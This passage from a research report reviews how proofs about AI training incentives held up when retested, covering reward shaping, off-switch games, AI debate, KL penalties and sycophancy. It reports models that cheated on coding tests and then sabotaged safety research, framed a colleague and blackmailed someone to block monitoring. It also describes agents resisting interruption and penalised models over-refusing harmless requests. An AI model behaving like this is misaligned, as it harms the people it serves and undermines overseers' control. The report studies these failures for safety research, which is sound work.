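Neither of the two robust versions produced a significant improvement. If the proofs explained the improvement seen elsewhere, these two should have done best, because their guarantee covers a group of 64. The randomised version also guarantees that no other equilibrium gives the group a higher reward than honesty, yet Peer Truth Serum worked well without that guarantee. The researchers conjecture that the extra reward for rarer answers reduces sycophancy. They add that the robust versions may have failed because their scores are noisier, since each score depends on only two other responses.

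Rewarding only the predictions, with no reward that depends on the answer, still reduced flips by 13.6 points, which the researchers say their analysis can't explain. Rewarding only surprisingly common answers made the model give the same answer to nearly everything. The outcome for the full reward is "held when tested" on SmolLM3-3B, but the experiments give little reason to credit the theorem for it.

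### Debate

Some questions are so hard that people can't tell whether a given answer is right. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training two AI systems to debate such questions before a human judge. One system gives an answer and breaks its argument into simpler claims. The other picks a claim to dispute, and they repeat this until the disagreement is small enough for the judge to settle.

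*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large software change. A reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, the programmer traces through the code, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library is in use, which the judge can check without reading the whole program.

The 2018 proof shows that honest play wins at equilibrium, where neither debater can do better by changing strategy. If an answer is wrong, at least one supporting claim must be false, so an honest opponent can dispute that claim and win. With enough rounds, a judge can settle questions far too complex to work through alone. However, the proof assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the false claim.

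Human debaters can't always find the flaw in a false argument. In experiments that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020, debaters made arguments that were clearly wrong, but nobody could say where. Suppose an argument has 100 steps and exactly one is false, but neither side can tell which. An opponent who has to choose one step to attack will miss the false one 99% of the time. The original theorem's outcome is therefore "premise failed".

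An earlier remedy required one debater to write out a complete argument that a person could check, which loses most of debate's efficiency gain. Brown-Cohen and colleagues instead have the opponent, called the estimator, assign a probability that each step is true, rather than find the false step. The other debater, called the prover, must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. In the example, the estimator can give every step a 99% chance of being true. The prover can't identify a mistake in any of these numbers, yet they are consistent with the argument always containing an error.

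Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover, using not much more computation than the prover does. An honest prover can also win if it has a stable argument, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. A correct proof that needs all 100 of its steps may be unstable, since a 1% doubt about each step could add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. The protocol then rejects a true answer. The method therefore needs stability to be useful, but not to reject false arguments.

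The main theorem in an earlier preprint was wrong. It defined stability using conditional probabilities (the probability of one step given others). Three of the co-authors found the error, and the corrected version uses the probability of each step on its own. The original theorem counts as "disproved", even though this change of premise repaired it.

The repaired theorem assumes that both sides play well, and training would still have to produce such players. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments with language models as debaters and judges that showed some signs of more accurate judgements on standard datasets. Those experiments came before the new protocol, so they don't test its guarantee.

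## How often later work found residual exploits

The table below covers 23 proofs about incentives. Later researchers checked 12 of them and found a residual exploit or an error in the proof in nine. The second column shows who tested each proof: the people who proposed it ("authors"), a later team that included at least one of them ("mixed"), or people with no part in the original work ("others"). Each proof appears once, with its outcome when used as its designers intended. The fitted curve has a short supporting argument but no published theorem.

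| Claim | Tested by | Setting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping keeps the best policy the same | Others (Grześ) | Worked example | Premise failed |
| Learned potentials make any advice harmless | Mixed (Behboudian and colleagues) | Gridworld | Disproved |
| Judging plans by the present reward function removes the incentive to change it | Others (Opryshko and colleagues) | Grids and simulated control | Held |
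| Tampering does not bias decoupled approval with policy gradients | Authors (Uesato and colleagues) | 3D simulation | Held |
| Tampering does not bias decoupled approval with corrected Q-learning | Authors (Uesato and colleagues) | 3D simulation | Premise failed |
| MONA removes the incentive to prepare later exploits | Authors (Farquhar and colleagues) | Language models and a grid | Held |
| Utility indifference removes the incentive to control the off switch | Mixed (Soares and colleagues) | Worked examples | Premise failed |
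| Q-learning ignores interruptions | Mixed (Leike and colleagues) | Gridworld | Held |
| A robot unsure of what people want lets them switch it off | Others (Carey; Neth) | Worked examples | Premise failed |
| DReST makes an agent neutral about when it stops | Authors (Thornley, Cullen and colleagues) | Grids and language models | Held |
| Invariant risk minimization ignores unstable features | Others (Rosenfeld and colleagues; Kamath and colleagues) | Worked examples and image classifiers | Premise failed |
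| Adversarial training removes an attribute | Others (Elazar and Goldberg) | Text classifiers | Premise failed |
| LEACE hides an attribute from linear readers | Authors (Belrose and colleagues) | Language-model representations | Held |
| Subtracting a fitted curve removes the reward for length | Others (Lamparth and colleagues) | Reward models choosing between a language model's answers | Premise failed |
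| Projection removes the reward for a feature | Authors (Lamparth and colleagues) | Worked examples | Premise failed |
| A minimal penalty stops sycophancy from growing | Nobody | None | Untested |
| Dr. GRPO adds no preference about length | Authors (Liu, Chen and colleagues) | Language models | Held |
| Correctness plus squared error rewards honest confidence and the best answer | Authors and others (Tan and colleagues) | Language models | Held |
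| A proper score makes the honest forecast best | Others (Bereket and Leskovec) | Language models trained with GRPO | Premise failed |
| The Bayesian Truth Serum reward favours honest answers | Authors (Mytsyk and colleagues) | Small language model | Held |
| The honest side wins a debate (2018) | Mixed (Barnes and Christiano) | Human debaters | Premise failed |
| Prover-estimator debate, first version | Authors (Brown-Cohen and colleagues) | Check of the proof | Disproved |
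| Prover-estimator debate, repaired version | Nobody | None | Untested |

### The counts

| Proofs counted | Held | Premise failed | Disproved | Untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Tested by others or a mixed team | 3 | 8 | 1 | – |
| Tested by others | 2 | 6 | 0 | – |
| Tested on language models | 6 | 2 | 0 | – |
| Tested by others on language models | 1 | 2 | 0 | – |

This report covers 23 known cases, some of them known mainly because somebody found a problem with them, so these shares are not estimates for all such proofs.

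Proofs held more often when only their authors tested them (six of nine) than when other or mixed teams did (three of 12). The results for language models look much better than the rest, but for five of the six successes, only the designers ran a direct test. Tan and colleagues also tested the sixth, the reward for correctness plus squared error.

Classifying a proof as "held" or "premise failed" is partly a matter of judgement. Four of the nine successes have a known exploit just outside their premises: MONA with outcome-dependent approval, LEACE within subgroups, interruptions with A2C, and the confidence reward with a logarithmic score. They count as successes because the guarantee held in the intended use. If any known exploit outside the premises counted as a failure, five proofs would be classified as "held" and 14 as "premise failed".

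### A survey of 30 papers

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 papers on reducing biases in training from preferences, mostly covering methods without proofs. For each paper, they asked whether optimising a policy against the corrected reward raised the true reward, and whether it changed any other unwanted feature. None of the papers gave enough evidence to establish success on both counts.

| Evidence | Papers |
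|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose under the optimised policy, but the paper did not track all the other relevant biases | 12 |
| The paper did not isolate or measure the effect on the policy's true reward | 13 |

For two of the five failures, the only evidence is the retest by Lamparth and colleagues. One is the fitted curve by Huang and colleagues, whose own paper reported only favourable results. The other is the length correction by Fein and colleagues. Lamparth and Fein worked on both this correction and the retest, so they were comparing their own method with a rival's, although they did report that theirs lost to the uncorrected reward model in one case, with a win rate of 46%. The retest also used the fitted curve only at its default strength. Huang and colleagues let users adjust this strength and got their best benchmark results with a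 higher value, so tuning might have changed some of the results.

Two of the other three failures involve the same technique, balancing the preference data by length. In Singhal and colleagues (2024), balancing cut the reward model's accuracy on one dataset from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The policy trained with balanced data won 44% of simulated comparisons with the standard policy on a second dataset and 57% on a third. In Bu and colleagues (2025), a policy trained this way won 25% of its comparisons and lost 45%. But balancing was only a baseline in that paper, and the paper's own method won more often than it lost, so the five papers are not five separate failed proposals.

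The last failure is less certain. Park and colleagues (2024) added a length penalty to DPO, and at one setting the win rate on a summarisation task fell from about 56% to about 45%. They described the drop as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is significant.

The 12 papers with gains include four methods already described: Shen and colleagues' pair of reward models, ODIN, Wang and colleagues' penalty on dependence, and Zhao and colleagues' fitted bias. A few of the 12 tracked one or two other features, such as length or how often the model refused harmless requests. None measured confidence under the optimised policy, the feature that rose in the GRPO experiment with a length penalty. Papadatos and Freedman's sycophancy probe is among the 13 undetermined cases. They measured sycophancy in the selected answers but not whether those answers were otherwise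 good.

This is a demanding standard, and Lamparth and colleagues formulated it only in 2026, after most of the papers had appeared. A method that doesn't meet it hasn't necessarily failed. The usual benchmarks are also somewhat informative. In a 2025 experiment that Lamparth and colleagues cite, Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the policies' results of 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. A high benchmark score is therefore encouraging, but many reward models with similar scores still produced policies of quite different quality.

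When a paper reported no margin of error, the survey judged the result only by the direction of the change. Most of the 12 reported gains have no margin of error, so some may be noise.

### Other retests

Several papers in the survey retested earlier methods as baselines, but the results are hard to interpret. Bu and colleagues rebuilt ODIN and found no advantage over an uncorrected policy: ODIN won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%. They compared the two after the same number of training steps, when ODIN's answers were about a fifth shorter, whereas the original ODIN evaluation used answers of equal length. Kim and colleagues (2026) got a length-controlled win rate of 12% for ODIN and 19% for the uncorrected policy. But their ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, which scored 17%, so the training run may have failed.

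A retest of a fixed length penalty gives clearer evidence of a substitute exploit. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied such a penalty to three language models, and the win rate still fell late in training. The penalised models had started to refuse requests out of excessive caution, which a length penalty doesn't prevent. They showed these refusals with examples but didn't measure how often the unpenalised models did the same.

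No one seems to have published a count of retests for proofs about incentives. The nearest equivalent is a review, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), which compares twelve families of methods that adapt rewards during training. It examines when their guarantees still hold in systems with common modern features, such as replaying old experience or rescaling rewards. The review could help researchers decide which proofs to retest, but it doesn't give a failure rate.

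Research on image classifiers has a longer record of retesting. Small changes to a picture can make a classifier mislabel it, and many papers have proposed defences against such attacks, mostly without proofs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven only hid the information that standard attacks use, so new attacks could get around them. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues then broke all thirteen defences they examined in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), even though the designers had tried to test them against tailored attacks.

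Certified defences, which come with a proof, have done better, but they guarantee only that no change below a certain size will alter the label. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that this size is typically below what people can see, so an attacker can exceed it without anyone noticing. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes one such attack, by Ghiasi and colleagues. The proofs were correct, but their premise that changes would stay below the certified size did not hold.

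### Biases in the count

Some biases make proofs about incentives look worse than they are, and others make them look better. There are too few cases to tell which effect is larger.

Failures are easier to record than successes, because a worked example is enough to show that a premise can fail, while a verdict of "held" requires a test on a running AI system. Four of the ten premise failures (shaping, utility indifference, the off-switch game and projection) rest on worked examples alone. If we count only tests on running AI systems, nine proofs held, five had a premise fail and one was disproved. Publication probably also favors failures, because a paper that finds a flaw in a known method is more newsworthy than one that confirms it.

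Few people retest these methods, and their designers don't always test the weakest points. The theorem on arbitrary advice went unrefuted for five years because, as Behboudian and colleagues point out, the original experiments never tested whether advice could change the best policy. When they repeated those experiments, an agent using the method again learned faster than one without advice, so an exact replication would have counted as a success.

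Retests also take a lot of work. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single attack would have defeated all thirteen defences, so they had to design attacks for each. For training methods, a retest also needs code and computing time. Heath chose MONA's grid experiment because its public code made it the easiest of the three to reproduce. This report doesn't count that reproduction as an independent test because it relied partly on stored results. Counting it would change the tally of proofs that held when tested by others from two of eight to three of nine.

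Newer proofs have also had less time to fail. Five of the nine proofs that held date from 2024 or later, compared with two of the ten whose premises failed. The fitted curve looked successful from 2024 until the retest in 2026, and some of the other recent successes may also fail when retested.

Readers can easily mistake an untested theorem for a reliable one, because no failures have been recorded. Shapira and colleagues say that reducing sycophancy is fairly easy with a reliable detector of agreement, because training can then penalise agreement directly. They think it matters more whether a minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one. Comparing the two would also be the first test of their penalty.

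## Which assumptions fail in practice

Ten of the 23 proofs failed because a premise did not hold. The table sorts these failures by premise. The last column lists related failures that don't count against a proof, because they arose in a variant of the method, in a method that has no proof, or in a calculated example.

| Premise | Proofs that failed | Related failures |
|---|---|---|
| The learner behaves as the proof assumes | Corrected Q-learning, once neural networks replaced a table; proper scores, once GRPO rescaled the rewards; the 2018 debate proof, because people couldn't always find the flaw | A2C, which learned to resist interruptions |
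| The checked data resemble what the model meets later | Invariant risk minimization, with too few environments; the fitted curve, which pooled answers to different prompts; projection, which removes the weight on length only for the audit data | LEACE, which leaked the attribute within subgroups |
| Feedback doesn't depend on outcomes | Utility indifference, when people press the button after bad luck | MONA, when approval came from a frozen model's results |
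| The shortcut can be measured accurately under optimization | Adversarial removal, when a new classifier found what the adversary had missed | The sycophancy penalty, with a detector that misses some agreement |
| Interference takes a particular form | None | Decoupled approval, with a button that raises only its own score |
| No other process selects the model | None | Short-sighted agents, which learned to cooperate under population-based training |
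| No substitute shortcut exists | None | A length penalty, which made a model overconfident |
| Conditions specific to one design | Shaping, when an episode ends at a state with non-zero potential; the off-switch game, when the robot's model of people is wrong | The confidence reward, with a logarithmic score |

Premises about the learner and premises about the checked data failed most often, in three proofs each. The sorting is partly a matter of judgement. For example, adversarial removal could also go in the first row, because its proof required the best possible adversary.

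The three premises with no counted failures may still fail, since few tests have strained them. For instance, developers routinely train several models and keep the best, but nobody seems to have tested MONA under that kind of selection. Readers assume that a named feature has no substitute when they take a proof about that feature as evidence that the model will behave better overall. The proof itself doesn't need that assumption.

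In four of the ten cases (utility indifference, corrected Q-learning, invariant risk minimization and projection), the researchers had pointed out the gap themselves.

### Behaviour that the reward never encouraged

A proof about incentives predicts behaviour only if training gets close to the best policy and the trained model keeps following the same incentives in new situations. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested the second condition with agents trained on a correct reward.

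One agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. When researchers tested the agent with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests. Half of the keys were useless and the detour delayed its reward, so a correct analysis of the objective would find no incentive to collect the extra keys.

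Another agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why ordinary training can leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal. Suppose an agent can earn up to 1 point per maze for finding cheese, and the cheese is in the corner of 99% of the mazes. An agent that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average. Training that stops within 0.01 points of the optimum may therefore never correct it.

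The proposed remedy is to let an adversary choose the mazes with the highest regret, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. The adversary would choose mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where this agent's regret can be as high as 1. If the agent can see the whole maze, some policy has zero regret in every maze, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has regret of at most ε in any maze or mixture of mazes it meets later.

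In tests on three maze tasks, ordinary training generalised correctly only when informative mazes made up about 10% of the training data for two tasks and 1% for the third. Training with the most flexible adversary succeeded with as little as 0.001% when the researchers gave the adversary exact regrets. With estimated regrets, it did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. The theorem is correct, but training did not always get close to the optimum that the theorem describes.

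*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also shows, more generally, that if a training environment fits two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments.

Earlier training can also shape what an agent pursues. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then another. They then tested each agent on pairs of objects it had not had to choose between in training. The agents' preferences were fairly consistent: a single score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often for about 90% of held-out pairs. Agents still favoured features of their first target after training on the second, even when the second target lacked those features. A proof about only the last stage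 of training would not cover these preferences.

Training can also strengthen a behaviour that is linked to a rewarded one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model to answer as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labelled A and refused those labelled B, while Bob did the opposite. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. Accuracy on A rose from 40% to 63%, and accuracy on B fell from 40% to zero, although the underlying questions were the same.

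They explain this with a model in which training changes only the weight wᵢ of each fixed policy. If wᵢ is proportional to exp(ηᵢ) and policy i earns an average reward of rᵢ, then gradient ascent changes ηᵢ at the rate

wᵢ · (rᵢ − the average reward of the mixture).

Training on A questions therefore favours Alice, along with her refusals on B, even though refusing earned no reward. The researchers built this example deliberately and don't expect natural failures to look much like it.

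### How reward hacking spreads to other behaviour

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that models which learned to cheat on coding tasks also became misaligned more broadly, such as by sabotaging safety research. Jose and Stastny (2026) independently reproduced the effect in *Shallow Beliefs*. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with GRPO on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. Their evaluations included opportunities to frame a colleague for misconduct and to blackmail someone to block a new monitoring system. Misalignment rose as the model learned to cheat, but not in runs where it never learned to.

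Training rewarded the model for passing tests and never for blackmail, so someone analyzing the objective would find no incentive to blackmail. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat but ended up about as aligned as models that had never cheated. The reward was the same with or without that wording, so nobody could have predicted the difference in alignment from the reward alone.

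Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model in advance that cheating was acceptable, using about 56,000 synthetic documents. The model expressed this view in conversation, but after learning to cheat it was more misaligned than models without the documents, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. The evidence on the prompts is also mixed, since another 2026 replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from them.

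Models trained on a version of the tasks without the loopholes did not become broadly misaligned, so a correct proof that an objective removes the incentive to cheat could also help prevent harms that the proof doesn't cover.

### Staying close to the starting policy

Designers often rely on the KL penalty to limit the damage from shortcuts they have missed, and weaker optimisation can help. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) optimised imperfect proxies in many small simulated environments. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward eventually fell as they optimised the proxy more strongly.

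*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines when a KL penalty is enough. The learned reward is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. The paper proves that if U is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average learned reward while its KL divergence from the starting policy is arbitrarily close to zero.

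To construct such a policy, take all answers with a reward above some large t and raise their total probability to c/t. Each of these answers is worth more than t, so the average reward rises by about c or more. If the starting policy gives such answers with probability p(t), the KL divergence is at most about

(c/t) · log(1/p(t)).

With a heavy tail, log(1/p(t)) grows more slowly than t, so this cost goes to zero.

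For example, suppose the chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a reward above 10,000 from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds more than 10 points to the average, with a KL divergence of about 0.02. With a threshold of a million, the same gain requires a KL divergence of about 0.0003. If the chance were exp(−t) instead, the required KL divergence would stay near 10 for any large t.

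If V is not heavy-tailed, a policy this close to the starting one can earn hardly any more true reward, even though its proxy reward can be enormous.

The penalty works if the error X has a light enough tail and is independent of the true reward V. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(U/β), where U = V + X is the reward used in training and β is the weight of the penalty. This factor equals exp(V/β) · exp(X/β). Under independence, exp(X/β) doesn't affect the distribution of V, so the policy selects for true reward as if there were no error. If the true reward has no upper limit, its average rises without limit as the penalty weakens (Theorem 4 of the paper).

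Assuming that the error is independent of V is a strong assumption. Suppose V has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the error is large only for answers with V between −1 and 1. Nearly all the answers with the very highest learned rewards will then be mediocre ones with a large error. Kwa and colleagues calculate that selecting for ever higher rewards brings the average V of the selected answers back to 0, even though the error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of V.

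One study tested two real reward models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, by scoring 30,000 random token sequences with each. It also scored 16,000 ordinary outputs from a chat model with the larger one. Most of the reward distributions looked light-tailed, but the larger model's distribution on random sequences was ambiguous. The study then searched for sequences with unusually high rewards. Using the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of more than 13.

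Heavy tails therefore don't seem to be a problem for these two models, though a search could miss rarer and more extreme rewards. But Gao and colleagues had already found that optimizing strongly against small reward models reduces true quality. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in those models depend on the true reward. They conclude that the KL penalty can't fully explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

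### A guarantee based on where the policy goes

*Correlated Proxies* offers a guarantee that doesn't require independent errors. It measures how much of its discounted time a policy spends taking each action in each state. Write μ for these shares under the trained policy and μ₀ for those under the base policy. The χ² divergence is the average of μ/μ₀ under the trained policy, minus 1. If the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r under the base policy, then

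gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) · [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the base policy and measured in its standard deviations.

The derivation starts by scaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ², so the remainder can add at most √(1 − r²)·√χ² to the proxy's gain. Subtracting this amount from the proxy's gain and dividing by r gives the bound.

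With a correlation of 0.8, a proxy gain of 1 and a χ² divergence of 2, the theorem guarantees that the true reward rises by at least 0.19. With a divergence of 4, the bound is −0.25, so the true reward might fall. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a policy with a positive bound exists. In a talk titled *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking* (2025), Laidlaw described the result more strongly, as a way to provably increase the true reward.

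Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty based on this bound in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better), with traffic and glucose scores in thousands.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
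| Glucose monitoring | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

For the language model, each answer counts as one action, so the last two columns differ only in the kind of divergence. The biggest improvement over the KL penalty was in glucose monitoring, where slightly lower insulin doses can add up to very different glucose levels. This raises a penalty on states but barely changes one on actions.

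These results show what the penalty can do when well tuned, because the researchers chose its strength using the true reward. Designers usually can't measure the true reward, so they can only estimate r.

The theorem also requires that the trained policy never do anything the base policy never does. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that this premise failed in some settings. The original method uses a neural network to estimate μ/μ₀, and this network got too little training to recognise unfamiliar behaviour. Training it longer greatly reduced the time policies spent outside the base policy's range. Liu, Sun and Zheng excluded those parts of the runs from their worst-case scores, so they did not measure how much harm the failure caused.

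### When the code departs from the proof

The clearest evidence on coding errors comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a program's output. The parameter ε sets this limit. If an attacker tries to tell whether a model's training data included a particular example, the attacker's true positive rate can be at most exp(ε) times the false positive rate, ignoring a small correction.

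In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited a training method with a claimed ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. Their attack correctly detected the extra image in 4.9% of the models trained on it and wrongly detected it in 0.17% of the others. The ratio of these rates is about 28, but an ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of only about 1.2. After accounting for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79.

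The cause was a mistake in calculating the noise, which the method adds in proportion to the largest effect one example could have. The code divided this effect by the batch size of 4,096 to account for averaging, but an earlier step had already done so, which made the noise 4,096 times too small. Correcting the mistake made the model significantly less accurate, so some of the method's strong performance had come from the error.

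Such errors are common. Cebere, Erb and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries (*Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, 2026). Their tool runs a program twice with the same random noise, on two datasets that differ by one person. If a step that shouldn't depend on the private data gives different results, the tool has found a leak.

Coding errors affect incentive proofs too, as with the PPO implementations that divide by answer length. Developers could test for this error by running the code on answers with equal rewards but different lengths, then comparing the weight on each token. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that a basic version of their audit would have taken about eight hours on one graphics processor, so such checks need not take much compute.

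### Using premises to find failures

Supporters of incentive proofs can argue that if a correct theorem's conclusion fails, one of its premises must have failed, so developers know where to look. Some cases support this, including reward shaping and proper scoring rules, where knowing which premise failed led to a simple fix that restored the original guarantee.

None of the other eight failures led to such a fix. Designers usually can't check Huang and colleagues' assumption about length, for example, because they lack a measure of true quality. No one can meet the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power, although its failure did prompt a new protocol.

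Checking a proof's premises does not reveal errors in the proof itself. The proof for the 2015 method for arbitrary advice was wrong, but a developer who checked every premise would have found no problem.

The extra keys, the refusals on B questions and the blackmail are harder to explain with this defence. The reward encouraged none of them, so a theorem that there was no incentive for them would have been true. Predicting behaviour from such a theorem also requires assuming that behaviour follows incentives in new situations, which a proof about the objective alone doesn't need. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' theorem covers new situations by requiring low regret in every situation the agent could meet. Designers must then be able to generate those situations, including the rare ones, and reward the agent correctly in each.
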